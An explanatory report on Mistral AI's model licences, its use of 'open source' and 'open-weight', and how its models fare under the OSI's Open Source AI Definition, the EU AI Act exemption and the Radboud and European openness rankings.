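# Open-source definitions, openness rankings and the open-washing charge against Mistral

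## What Mistral has released and what it has called it

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and coding assistants. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded it in April 2023, and it released its first model that September. From the start, Mistral has let anyone download many of its models and has presented itself as the open alternative to companies such as OpenAI, whose customers mostly use models they cannot download. It has often called its downloadable models "open source". Critics say that Mistral publishes the finished models but withholds the training data and most of the code used to produce them. They call this open-washing, which means taking credit for openness without providing what openness is supposed to provide.

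### The parts of a model release

A developer trains a language model by running a very large body of text through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts the text well. Mistral 7B, the company's first model, has 7.3 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 4, its newest flagship, has about a trillion. A first, general round of training produces a base model. Further training on examples of requests and good replies produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind that people chat with. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purposes.

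But the weights are only what comes out at the end. A developer can publish or withhold each of the other parts separately:

- the training data, both for the base model and for the later tuning
- the code that collected and filtered the data, and the code that ran the training
- documentation, which can be anything from a one-page model card to a paper that lists data sources and describes the whole recipe
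- the licence, the legal text that sets out what people may do with the files

Code for running a finished model is a different thing from training code, and Mistral does publish it, as a package called mistral-inference.

Mistral has disclosed very little about its training data. *Mixtral of experts* (2023), Mistral's announcement of its second model, describes the training data only as "data extracted from the open Web". The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that examines models component by component, lists downloadable weights in its *Mistral Large 3* entry but no information on the pretraining or fine-tuning data. The chat version of Mistral 7B was a partial exception, because Mistral (2023) wrote that it had tuned the model on public instruction datasets with "no proprietary data", though it did not name the datasets.

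Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data can measure how the model behaves, but cannot find out which texts it was trained on, check whether those texts included benchmark questions, or rebuild the model from scratch.

### Open weight, open source and open-washing

"Open weight" means that a model's weights can be downloaded. Le Recul, a French publication that checks AI companies' promises, warns in *Mistral Large 4* (2026) that downloadable weights do not guarantee free use, because that depends on the licence.

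The term "open source" comes from software, where its meaning is fairly settled. The source code is public, and the licence lets anyone use, change and share it, including for profit. The term is contested for AI. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source software licences, published a definition in October 2024 that also requires training code and a detailed description of the data. But many companies apply the term to any model with public weights.

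A model with open weights can fall short of open source because its licence is too restrictive or because parts of the release are missing. These problems are separate, so a complaint about one doesn't establish the other. Mistral Large 3 has a fully permissive licence, but Mistral has not disclosed its training data. Codestral, a coding model from 2024, had downloadable weights, but its licence ruled out commercial use, so it would have failed even the older open-source test for software.

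The charge of open-washing can concern a product's label or a company's image. DataEthics.eu, a Danish think tank, applies the word to Meta for announcing a particular model, Llama 3, as "open source", and to OpenAI for promoting itself as an open organisation when it began and later closing up. Readers can test the complaint about Meta by comparing the announcement with the release. OpenAI's image, however, could mislead even if every product label were accurate. Critics have made both complaints about Mistral. The "open source" label also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act exempts providers of some open-source models from certain duties.

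### Releases and licences

Mistral released Mistral 7B on 27 September 2023 under Apache 2.0, an OSI-approved licence that allows use, change and resale. Mixtral 8x7B followed on 11 December under the same licence. In his blog post *Mixtral of experts*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Mistral's new paid service listed Mixtral as "Mistral-small", below a better, closed model called "Mistral-medium". Mistral released another closed model, Mistral Large, in February 2024. Wikipedia's article *Mistral AI* counted two models with published weights as of March 2024, and three that customers could reach only through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's servers.

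On 29 May 2024, Mistral introduced a middle category with Codestral, whose new Non-Production License allowed only research and non-commercial use. Mistral (2024) explained the restriction by saying that partners were building "high-margin products" with its models and that this did not always contribute to its own success or independence. It said it would continue to release other models under Apache 2.0. A separate Research License covered Mistral Large 2 that summer. Anyone with a purpose that this licence does not expressly authorise must ask for a further licence, which Mistral may grant "in Mistral AI's sole discretion".

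In January 2025 Mistral pledged to return to Apache 2.0 for its general-purpose models (Willison, 2025). The same month it released a new Codestral without public weights. Mistral kept the pledge for the small models that followed and, in December 2025, for Mistral Large 3, then its most capable model.

But in December 2025 Mistral also released Devstral 2, a coding model with a new kind of restriction. The ordinary MIT licence is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) keeps the MIT wording, including permission to deal in the model "without restriction", but adds a clause that denies all rights to any company with worldwide revenue above $20 million a month. The clause also covers modified versions, whoever makes them. Mistral released Medium 3.5, its April 2026 flagship, under a modified MIT licence too.

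The table groups the main releases by their licence terms. It uses the licence list in Mistral's *Model weights*, the licence badges beside Mistral's current models, and the version dates in Mistral's *Models Overview*. For Voxtral TTS, a speech model, it uses Le Recul's reading of the catalogue.

| Terms | Permitted use | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Any, including commercial | Mistral 7B (Sept 2023), Mixtral 8x7B (Dec 2023), Mistral NeMo (July 2024), Mistral Small 3 (Jan 2025), Mistral Large 3 and Ministral 3 (Dec 2025), Mistral Small 4 (2026) |
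| Non-Production License | Research and non-commercial | Codestral (May 2024) |
| Research License | Research; otherwise by permission | Mistral Large 2 (July 2024), Ministral 8B (Oct 2024), Pixtral Large (Nov 2024) |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | Non-commercial | Voxtral TTS (March 2026) |
| Modified MIT | Commercial, with conditions; for Devstral 2, no rights above $20 million monthly revenue | Devstral 2 (Dec 2025), Mistral Medium 3.5 (April 2026) |
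| Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Any, but model-hosting businesses need a separate licence for commercial use | Mistral Large 4 (Oct 2026) |
| No public weights at release | Through Mistral's service | Mistral Medium (Dec 2023), Mistral Large (Feb 2024), Codestral 25.01 (Jan 2025) |

Mistral Large 4 had no public licence for its first three weeks. Mistral made it available through the API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. Three days later, Le Recul found "Coming soon" under both "Weights" and "License" in the technical documentation. In the catalogue, the other open models each had a named licence, but Large 4 was marked only "OPEN".

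The weights went up on the hosting site Hugging Face on 29 October. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, identifies the licence as the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, an adaptation of MIT. Anyone may use the model, change it, train it further and pass it on, commercially or not, but a firm that runs a "Model as a Service" business, directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. The term covers letting outsiders use the model through an API or hosted endpoint with substantial control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A company that sells software with Large 4 built into particular features does not need the extra licence. Cornelißen thinks the boundary is blurred for products whose customers can prompt the model very freely, and advises asking Mistral first.

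Large 4's terms exclude different users than Devstral 2's do. A large bank may use Large 4 but needs a further agreement to use Devstral 2; the reverse is roughly true for a small hosting company. Large 4's terms are also more restrictive than Apache 2.0, the license Mistral had given Large 3 less than eleven months earlier.

Mistral's summaries of its own terms can also mislead. Le Recul quotes a pricing-page answer from October 2026 in which Mistral says that open-weight models such as Mistral 7B are Apache 2.0 "for research/individual use" and that commercial deployment requires a Mistral licence. Apache 2.0 has no such limit, and Mistral says on its *Model weights* page that the licence permits use "without any constraints". This looks more like careless drafting than a change of policy, but a business that relied on the pricing page would think it had fewer rights than it has.

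### The company's own words

Mistral used the term "open-weight" on its first day of releases. In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), the statement that accompanied Mistral 7B, the company predicted a "pivotal role" for "open-weight generative models" and presented itself as an alternative to an "emerging AI oligopoly". It also mentioned models and tools "we release under open-source licences", a phrase that describes the licence but does not specify what else a release contains. Mistral said in the same statement that it would sell proprietary models alongside the open ones, so its later closed models did not break a promise to open everything.

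By December 2023 Mistral was using "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably. Its Mixtral announcement called the model the "strongest open-weight model with a permissive license" and, further down, called the instruction-tuned version "the best open-source model". A documentation entry for an update of Mistral 7B, which Mistral (2024) dates to 22 May 2024, describes it in French as the company's first "open source" model. A week later Mistral introduced the Non-Production License, its first restriction on commercial use. In the same statement, it called "openness" a safeguard for transparency and accountability.

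Mistral used "open-source" most loosely in its documentation. A list of models that was current in the second half of 2025 began "We open-source both pre-trained models and instruction-tuned models", but it included Codestral under the Non-Production License and Mistral Large under the Research License. Here "open-source" evidently meant only that the weights were available, even if the license did not allow business use.

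When Mistral (2025) announced the Mistral 3 family on 2 December 2025, it wrote of "open-sourcing our models", placed Large 3 among "open-source models" and promised customers "the transparency and control of open-source models". It also called Large 3 one of the best "permissive open weight models in the world". Andreas Liesenfeld (2025), a researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, responded the same day on the European Open Source AI Index website, accusing Mistral of open-washing by conflating "open-weight" with "open-source". Liesenfeld argued that nobody can properly evaluate the model or test its compliance without documented data.

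Mistral has used "open-weight" since September 2023, and more than two years later it was still writing "open-source" in its largest announcement of the year. This timing does not fit the account from DataEthics.eu, which says that critics once considered Mistral an open-washer but that it "quickly changed and now calls itself 'open weight'".

The evidence for a shift during 2026 is stronger. Mistral now advertises "frontier open-weight models you own and control" on its home page, and in *Models Overview* it divides its range into "open-weight and commercial" models. Le Recul counted six uses of "open-weight" or "open weights" in the October preview of Large 4. When Mistral later released the weights, it headed the announcement "now open weight". But it used both terms in one sentence of the preview, comparing Large 4 with "the strongest open-source models globally" and with "any open-weight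 model" from the US or Europe.

The company's executives have not made the switch either. Dotson (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*, quotes two of them on the day of the release. Pierre Stock, the vice president of science, referred to "ML4 OSS" (OSS usually stands for open-source software) and then to "the open-weight version". Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, said that "open source is essential" to keep advanced AI from ending up with a few actors.

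Mensch had made a related appeal in a July LinkedIn post, urging businesses to adopt open-source models and train their own systems. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* summarises the post and notes that Mistral sells products for this purpose. The article paraphrases him using both "open-source models" and "open models", so it is weak evidence for his exact words. His October statement is quoted directly but names no model, so it is more relevant to what Mistral stands for in public than to how it labels any one release.

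## Whether Mistral's models meet the definitions of open source AI

Two documents set criteria for "open source" AI. The OSI's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), published in October 2024, is a pass/fail test for using the label. The EU's AI Act specifies which models qualify for its open-source exemption. Mistral's Apache 2.0 models fail the OSAID because Mistral withholds training code and information about the training data, but most of them could still qualify for the EU exemption.

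### What the OSAID requires

The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) older definition, for software, requires source code in the form that a programmer would prefer to work on. The equivalent for a language model is less obvious, because nobody writes one line by line. According to the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear answer when the OSI began work on the question. The OSI also wanted to combat open-washing, which its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* describes as calling AI systems open source when their licences contain restrictions. That complaint doesn't apply to a model under Apache 2.0.

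The Open Source Initiative settled on four freedoms. Anyone must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, a developer must provide three things:

- **Data information:** a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must cover where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and must list the data that others can get, including for a fee.
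- **Code:** the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under OSI-approved licences.
- **Parameters:** the weights, under OSI-approved terms.

The requirements are the same whether a developer describes its product as a system, a model or just weights. A company that calls only its weights open source must still provide the data information and code behind them.

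The OSAID does not require developers to publish all their training data. In its FAQ, the Open Source Initiative sorts data into four classes according to what the law allows:

| Class of data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Share it |
| Public: others can inspect it while it stays online | Disclose it, with full details of where to find it |
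| Obtainable: others can get it, possibly for a fee | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable: for example, personal medical records | Describe it in detail |

For the last class, the OSI gives the example of a hospital that reads the description and builds a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' data. The FAQ is slightly stricter than the definition on open data, since the definition requires only a list of publicly available data and where to obtain it.

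### Mixtral, component by component

Mixtral 8x7B is a good model to test because the OSI examined it too.

Mixtral's parameters meet the OSAID's requirements because anyone can download them under Apache 2.0. Its code meets them only in part. Mistral publishes code for running the model but has not released the code that filtered the data and trained the model. The OSAID requires that code too, so Mixtral fails the definition for that reason alone.

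It also fails the data information requirement. Mistral has said only that the training data came from the open web and has not named any sources. Much of that data is presumably "public" under the OSI's classification, so Mistral would have to list where to find it and disclose its methods for selecting and filtering it. A skilled person working only from Mistral's description would have to guess at nearly every decision that shaped the dataset.

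Mistral Large 3 fails for the same reasons, despite its Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral may also be unable to share some of its later training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes terms that allow Mistral to train on conversations from users of free and some paid plans unless they opt out. Stanford gave Mistral a score of zero on disclosing its main sources of such data. The OSAID would let Mistral keep the conversations private, but would require a detailed description of them.

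In terms of the four freedoms, people can use and share Mixtral without restriction. They can modify it by fine-tuning, though they can't change how Mistral trained it. They can study its behaviour and architecture but not the data or process that produced it. So Mistral can accurately say that it released Mixtral "under an open-source licence", but Mixtral isn't an open-source model under the OSAID.

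### How the OSI tested Mixtral

In early May 2024, while the OSI was still drafting its definition, it asked for volunteers to check existing systems against draft 0.0.8. Three people reviewed Mistral: Mark Collier of the OpenInfra Foundation, Jean-Pierre Lorre of the French software company LINAGORA, and Cailean Osborne of the University of Oxford and the Linux Foundation.

The Open Source Initiative's checklist for that draft required eleven components: five kinds of data information, four kinds of code, and the model's architecture and parameters. For each one, the reviewers had to find the legal document covering it and decide whether that document let people use, study, modify and share the component. The datasets themselves were optional.

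This proved difficult. People who built the systems had helped the OSI with some earlier reviews, but nobody from Mistral took part. The *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, which the OSI posted on its forum, describes "wide knowledge gaps" across the seven systems that volunteers reviewed without their creators. The volunteers had to search for documents across code repositories, technical reports and blog posts, and most of the review sheets had many blanks.

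A participant pointed the OSI to the Radboud ranking, in which Liesenfeld and his colleague Mark Dingemanse score models for openness. In a follow-up post, the OSI wrote that "based on this information" it was now classifying Mixtral as not aligned with the definition, because Mistral had not released its data pre-processing code under an OSI-approved licence.

The OSI's verdict and the Radboud ranking are therefore not independent confirmations that Mixtral isn't open source. The OSI supplied the rule that a model without this code fails, but it relied on Liesenfeld and Dingemanse for the fact that Mixtral lacked the code. If they had been wrong about that, the OSI would have repeated the mistake.

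The verdict still holds under version 1.0, which kept the requirement that Mixtral had failed and spelled out more fully what developers must disclose about data. Even without the ranking, Mistral's own description of the training data is enough to show that Mixtral fails version 1.0.

Another weakness of the exercise was that reviewers checked for documents and licences but did not try to rebuild any system. Jason Brooks, a forum participant, asked whether anyone had checked that a skilled person could do so from the listed components. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, replied that the review was meant to confirm this, but couldn't if volunteers were unable to find the components. The weakness matters more for the models that passed than for Mixtral, since a model that lacks a required component fails with or without a rebuilding test.

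In its FAQ, the Open Source Initiative divides the systems it analysed into three groups:

| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would probably pass with different licences or legal terms | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Failed | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

The OSI gives one explanation for all the failures: the systems lack required components, have unsuitable legal terms, or both. Mixtral's licence was fine, so its problem must be missing components. The OSI also says that the results "are not certifications of any kind" and that it will not review individual AI systems in future. So there is no official OSI ruling on Mixtral, and there won't be one on Large 3 or Large 4 unless the OSI changes its policy.

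### The dispute over the definition

Mistral's failure carries less weight if the OSAID is a bad definition, and people have attacked it from several directions.

Some critics think the OSI's definition is too lenient because it lets developers keep training data private. Julia Ferraioli started a discussion on the OSI's forum titled *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. Dingemanse supported Ferraioli there, arguing that openness lags furthest behind in datasets and that a definition that is vague about them risks being "toothless and vulnerable to open-washing".

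The Open Source Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Laws that permit training on a text often forbid sharing it, a work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another, and privacy law protects medical records. The OSI also denies that training data is the AI equivalent of source code. Its volunteer groups had concluded that someone who wants to modify a system needs the training and data-processing code more than the data.

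Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the non-profit institute Ai2, accepted much of this in Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI*, written about a slightly later draft. Ai2 publishes its training data, but Lambert wrote that only part of its open dataset, Dolma, was entirely free of copyright and privacy questions. He also pointed out that developers who name their data sources attract lawsuits and criticism that secretive developers avoid.

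These are good reasons for Mistral not to republish the web pages it trained on, but much weaker reasons to withhold a description of them or the code that filtered them. Commercial secrecy is a more likely explanation for that, but the OSAID has no exception for trade secrets, which is partly why the legal commentary in Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* calls the data requirement "rather expansive".

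Other critics reject any pass/fail test. In the same forum post, Dingemanse argued that a single definition gives companies a "single pressure point" for lobbying, and that it is safer to score many aspects of openness separately. The Wolters Kluwer commentary argues for tiers, like those in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, on the grounds that few AI projects will be able to meet an all-or-nothing standard. Maffulli answered on the forum that the AI definition would stay binary, like the software definition.

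Some people think openly licensed weights are enough to make a model open source. Lambert describes a camp that defines open source AI as whatever it can take off the shelf and use easily. This view has some practical support. In a weekly summary of the forum on the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition*, one contributor noted that developers had successfully fine-tuned models from Meta and Mistral without knowing what was in the original training data. The weights and a permissive licence may be all that someone needs to build a chatbot that handles insurance claims, but they are nearly useless for finding out whether Mixtral trained on a particular newspaper's archive.

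Most of these disagreements do not affect whether Mistral's models count as open source. If the OSI required the data itself, Mixtral would still fail, with one more required item missing. A graded system would give Mixtral partial credit for its weights and licence, but would not support an unqualified claim to be open source. The models under Apache 2.0 would pass only if open weights and an open licence were enough. Devstral 2 and Large 4 would fail even then, because their licences exclude certain businesses.

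The OSAID result also affects companies that build on Mistral's models. Maffulli closed one forum discussion by stating that models derived from AI that isn't open source can't be open source either. A developer could fine-tune Mixtral on public data and publish all the fine-tuning code, and the resulting model would still fail the definition because of what Mistral withheld.

### The AI Act's exemption

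The AI Act sets a much lower bar for disclosure. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and the European Commission's *Article 53* gives their providers four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation, including on training and testing, for the authorities to see on request.
2. Give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products.
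3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Article 53(2) exempts a provider from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not require training code or anything like the data information that the OSAID requires.

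The Act's drafters evidently thought this was enough, since Recital 102, part of the explanatory preamble, treats such models as ensuring "high levels of transparency and openness". The European Commission is more careful in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It acknowledges that an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or copyright compliance, and gives this as the reason the third and fourth duties still apply. The public summary of training content is less detailed than the OSAID requires. According to the Wolters Kluwer commentary, this difference is not a contradiction, because the Act governs access to the EU market and the OSAID governs a label.

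inno3, a French consultancy on open source, is less relaxed about the difference. It calls the Act's definition "minimalist", because it guarantees neither access to training data nor a practical chance of replicating the model, and argues that this opens the door to open-washing. One of its examples is the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B.

The Act is stricter about licences. According to the European Commission, people must be free to access, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, sets a threshold on the number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for specific uses. Charging businesses for use "over a certain scale" also counts as monetisation, which rules out the exemption. Optional paid services do not count as monetisation, so Mistral can sell API access to a model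 as long as the weights are also freely available.

The guidelines are looser than the OSAID about restrictions on use. The OSAID requires freedom to use the system "for any purpose", while the guidelines allow a licence to restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights, provided that the restriction is proportionate and non-discriminatory.

The following results come from applying these rules to Mistral's licences. They are interpretations of the guidelines, not Commission decisions, and assume that each model counts as general-purpose.

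| Mistral models | OSAID | AI Act exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 models, such as Mixtral 8x7B, Small 4 and Large 3 | Fail: missing training code and data information | Could qualify, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Codestral (2024), Large 2 | Fail: also the licence | No: research or non-commercial use only |
| Devstral 2 | Fail: also the licence | No: excludes companies above a revenue limit |
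| Large 4 | Fail: also the licence | No: hosting businesses need a separate commercial licence |
| API-only models | Fail: also no public weights | No: no public weights |

The Devstral 2 result goes slightly beyond the Commission's examples, which mention user thresholds but not revenue thresholds. But a licence that denies all rights to large companies clearly doesn't let everyone use the model freely.

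The two definitions disagree on the first row. Large 3 could meet the AI Act's definition of open source while failing the OSAID's. To qualify under the Act, Mistral would also have to publish adequate usage information, including the model's capabilities, its limitations and what a developer needs to integrate it.

The exemption spares Mistral two sets of paperwork per model, a smaller benefit than the attention it gets might suggest. It also frees providers from appointing a representative in the EU, but that duty applies only to companies based outside the EU, and Mistral is French. Mistral already offers a documentation download for Large 3, so it may not be relying on the exemption at all.

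A provider that wrongly claims the exemption now risks enforcement by the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to the exemption.

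### Systemic risk and the largest models

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can also designate models itself. According to *Recital 104*, transparency and an open-source licence are not enough to excuse a provider of these models from its obligations.

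Mistral classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. If that is right, Large 3 can still qualify for the exemption. If not, the model loses the exemption despite its Apache 2.0 licence, and Mistral takes on further duties, such as assessing and reducing the model's risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft.

Large 4 is more likely to be above the threshold of 10^25 operations. Cornelißen reports that it uses about 49 billion of its trillion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and that Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so Large 4 would reach the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a reasonable rate for Nvidia's older H100, that would take about 76 days. A flagship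 model could easily have trained for that long, but this rough estimate can't show that Large 4 did.

Large 4's licence rules out the exemption, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. Mistral must therefore give the authorities and its business customers full documentation, and if the model does pose systemic risk, Mistral must also meet the extra safety duties.

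## How Mistral's models score in openness rankings

A pass/fail definition gives Mixtral, which anyone can download and use, the same result as a model that only Mistral can run. Rankings can distinguish between such models because they score each part of a release separately. In the Radboud ranking, Mistral's early models score far above ChatGPT but far below models whose developers publish their data and training code. Mistral Large 3 is in the bottom third of the ranking's successor, the European Open Source AI Index.

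### How the Radboud ranking works

In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) surveyed 40 text generators that their makers advertised as "open" or "open source", plus ChatGPT as a closed reference point. They scored each system on 14 dimensions, giving 1 point for open, 0.5 for partial and 0 for closed, and added up the points. They weighted every dimension equally for simplicity, but say other weightings are possible.

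The judgements are based only on what a system's makers have published. Anyone can propose a judgement by submitting a link to the evidence, and an expert reviews it before it goes into the table. A reader who doubts a score can therefore look up the cell and the document that supports it.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse treat openness as a matter of degree because a language model has many parts and a developer can release each fully, partly or not at all. A yes/no verdict omits most of that information. They think it is even worse to rely on a single feature such as the licence, since a company could put an approved licence on the weights, the part that is hardest to inspect, and get full credit for being open source. They compare this to fair trade coffee, a grassroots scheme whose standards, in their view, Starbucks and Nestlé weakened after joining.

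They also call publishing only the weights "homeopathic openness" and argue that a company has many options between that and publishing everything.

After the paper came out, the project kept updating its table online until the European index replaced it. These are some of the final scores:

| Model | Developer | Score out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B Instruct | Ai2 | 12.5 |
| BLOOMZ | BigScience, a research collaboration | 12.0 |
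| OpenChat 3.5 7B | Tsinghua University | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B-Instruct | Mistral | 5.5 |
| Mistral NeMo | Mistral | 5.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Mistral | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Meta | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 0.5 |

Mistral 7B-Instruct's 5.5 is exactly the median of the 45 models in the final table, leaving out ChatGPT.

### Where Mistral 7B's points come from

| Dimension | What has to be available | Judgement | Points |
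|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Code for data processing and training | Partial | 0.5 |
| Base data | Training data of the base model | Closed | 0 |
| Base weights | Weights of the base model | Open | 1 |
| Tuning data | Data used for instruction tuning | Closed | 0 |
| Tuned weights | Weights of the instruction-tuned model | Partial | 0.5 |
| Code documentation | Enough detail to replicate or extend the code | Closed | 0 |
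| Architecture | Description of the model, hardware and training setup | Partial | 0.5 |
| Preprint | Archived paper covering the whole system | Partial | 0.5 |
| Peer-reviewed paper | The same, after academic review | Closed | 0 |
| Model card | Summary of architecture, training and evaluation | Closed | 0 |
| Datasheet | Structured account of data collection | Closed | 0 |
| Package | Versioned software package | Partial | 0.5 |
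| API | Unrestricted access through an API | Open | 1 |
| Licence | Open-source or "responsible AI" licence | Open | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **5.5** |

The model earns 2.5 of the 3 available points for base weights, tuned weights and licence, and 0 of 3 for base data, tuning data and datasheet. The other eight dimensions add 3 points. Someone who only wants to run and adapt the model might reasonably count just the first group, which gives a score of 83%, while an auditor who wants to know what it was trained on would count the second group, which gives zero.

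Moderate changes to the weighting move Mistral 7B-Instruct's score but leave it far below OLMo's. Mistral 7B-Instruct gets 39% of the available points when all dimensions count equally. Doubling the three data dimensions lowers that to 32%, and doubling the weights and licence dimensions raises it to 47%. OLMo gets 91% with either change. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted that companies would argue for giving the most weight to whatever is easiest to release, and suspected that this was one reason Meta and Mistral branded open-weight models as open source.

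Two models can also reach the same total in opposite ways. WizardLM-7B, from Microsoft and Peking University, scores 5.5 like Mistral 7B-Instruct, but it gets only 1 of 3 on weights and licence and 1.5 of 3 on data. The two would suit very different users, which the total doesn't show.

Some of the individual scores are also questionable. Under the published definition, base weights count as fully open only if the training procedure is also open. Mistral's isn't, so its base weights should probably score 0.5. Its tuned weights can be downloaded under Apache 2.0 and seem to deserve the full point. If both scores are wrong, the errors cancel out in the total.

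The bigger problem is in Mixtral's row, which scores 1.5 points less than Mistral 7B-Instruct's because its source code and API cells are both marked closed. But Mistral was selling API access to Mixtral when it announced the model, and a commercial API should earn half a point. Mistral also published code for running both models, so it is hard to see why only Mistral 7B-Instruct gets partial credit for code. With half a point in each cell, Mixtral would score 5.0. The gap between 5.5 and 4.0 is therefore poor evidence that Mistral became more secretive between September and December 2023. Correcting these cells would not change the fact that the OSI took from the ranking, which is that the data-processing code is missing.

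Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also acknowledge that their assessment of training data is "relatively superficial". Developers often combine and edit datasets in ways that are hard to retrace, and documentation rarely explains how the data went into training. This makes the high scores for data less certain, but it has little effect on Mistral 7B's score because there is almost nothing to assess.

### Did Mistral drag the average down?

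OpenChat is built on Mistral 7B but scores 4 points more than Mistral's own chat version. Its developers released their code, wrote a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper, and provided a software package. They could not disclose Mistral's base data, and the table also marks their own tuning data and datasheet as closed. OpenChat ranks joint fourth even though it gets no points for data, and it would fail the OSAID.

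This complicates Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's claim that Meta and Mistral have "collectively dragged the average level of openness down" because their weights are so widely used. They argue that some smaller developers have stopped making their own models and now build on these two companies' weights, inheriting their secrecy about training data.

The final table supports this for Meta but not for Mistral. The average score, excluding ChatGPT, is 5.9. Mistral's own three models and the three built on Mistral 7B (OpenChat, NeuralChat and Geitje Ultra) average 6.2, and removing all six would leave the overall average at 5.9. The 17 models that come from Meta or use its Llama weights average 4.4, and without them the overall average would rise to 6.8.

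The complaint still has some merit. OpenChat's developers could have scored another point by starting from a base model with public training data, such as Pythia. The claim might also be about the models people actually use, in which case one popular model with closed data would matter more than ten obscure open ones. But the table has no usage figures, and a developer who builds on Mistral's weights can evidently be much more open than Mistral.

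### Mistral Large 3 in the European index

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched the European Open Source AI Index in February 2025. It still scores openness by its parts, an approach they compare to the World Press Freedom Index, which combines several measures for each country. The new index covers image, code, video and audio models as well as text, and lets users filter models by the features they need.

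The European Open Source AI Index is also stricter about licences than the old table, which gave full credit for either an OSI-approved licence or a responsible AI licence, which forbids harmful uses. The index's standard is that OSI-approved licences cover the whole project, including the data sources and training code. An Apache 2.0 licence on the weights alone doesn't meet it.

As of April 2026, the European Open Source AI Index entry for Large 3 records these findings:

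- **Available:** base weights and tuned weights, with Apache 2.0 as the licence
- **Limited:** a model card that mostly explains how to run the model
- **Missing:** pretraining data, fine-tuning data, training code, code documentation, information on hardware, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper and a datasheet

In the ranking that Dingemanse and Liesenfeld published on 27 August 2026, Large 3 is 96th of 123 models. The models from 90th to 101st are in reverse alphabetical order, from XVERSE to BitNet, which suggests that these twelve are tied and that Large 3's exact place means little. Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT OSS rank higher, while Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen and xAI's Grok 2 rank lower. Mistral NeMo, from 2024, is 73rd.

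The index shows the same pattern as the old table. It lists six models with a Mistral base, and all six rank above both NeMo and Large 3.

The August ranking predates Mistral Large 4. The model would probably lose credit for its licence, which isn't OSI-approved, but could gain some for hardware because Mistral has disclosed how many Nvidia chips it used for training. Cornelißen says a detailed technical report is due, and that could earn credit for a preprint if it covers data and training.

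### The evidence behind the Large 3 entry

The entry for Large 3 was unreliable at first. In the version of 26 December 2025, more than three weeks after the model's release, the European Open Source AI Index supported several judgements with links to pages about Mistral 7B:

| Item | Evidence in December 2025 | Evidence in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning data | Model page for Mistral 7B-Instruct | No information provided |
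| Training code | "Minimal code to run our 7B model" | None found |
| Preprint | The 2023 Mistral 7B paper, judged partial | None found |
| Licence | Mistral 7B-Instruct's model page | Apache 2.0 |
| Release date | February 2025 | December 2025 |

Somebody had apparently copied an old Mistral entry and changed only part of it. The April version fixes the date and links to Large 3's own pages for the weights, but its model card link leads to MiniMax-M2.5, another company's model.

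If anything, the mistakes made Mistral look better than it was, since the December entry gave Large 3 partial credit for a paper about a different model. Both versions record that Mistral disclosed nothing about the pretraining data. But anyone who cited the December entry as an examination of Large 3 would have been relying largely on an examination of a model more than two years older.

### Liesenfeld's charge

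Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of open-washing for calling Large 3 open source without documenting its data. He also credited the model with filling a gap for high-performance European models and helping organisations keep control of their data locally.

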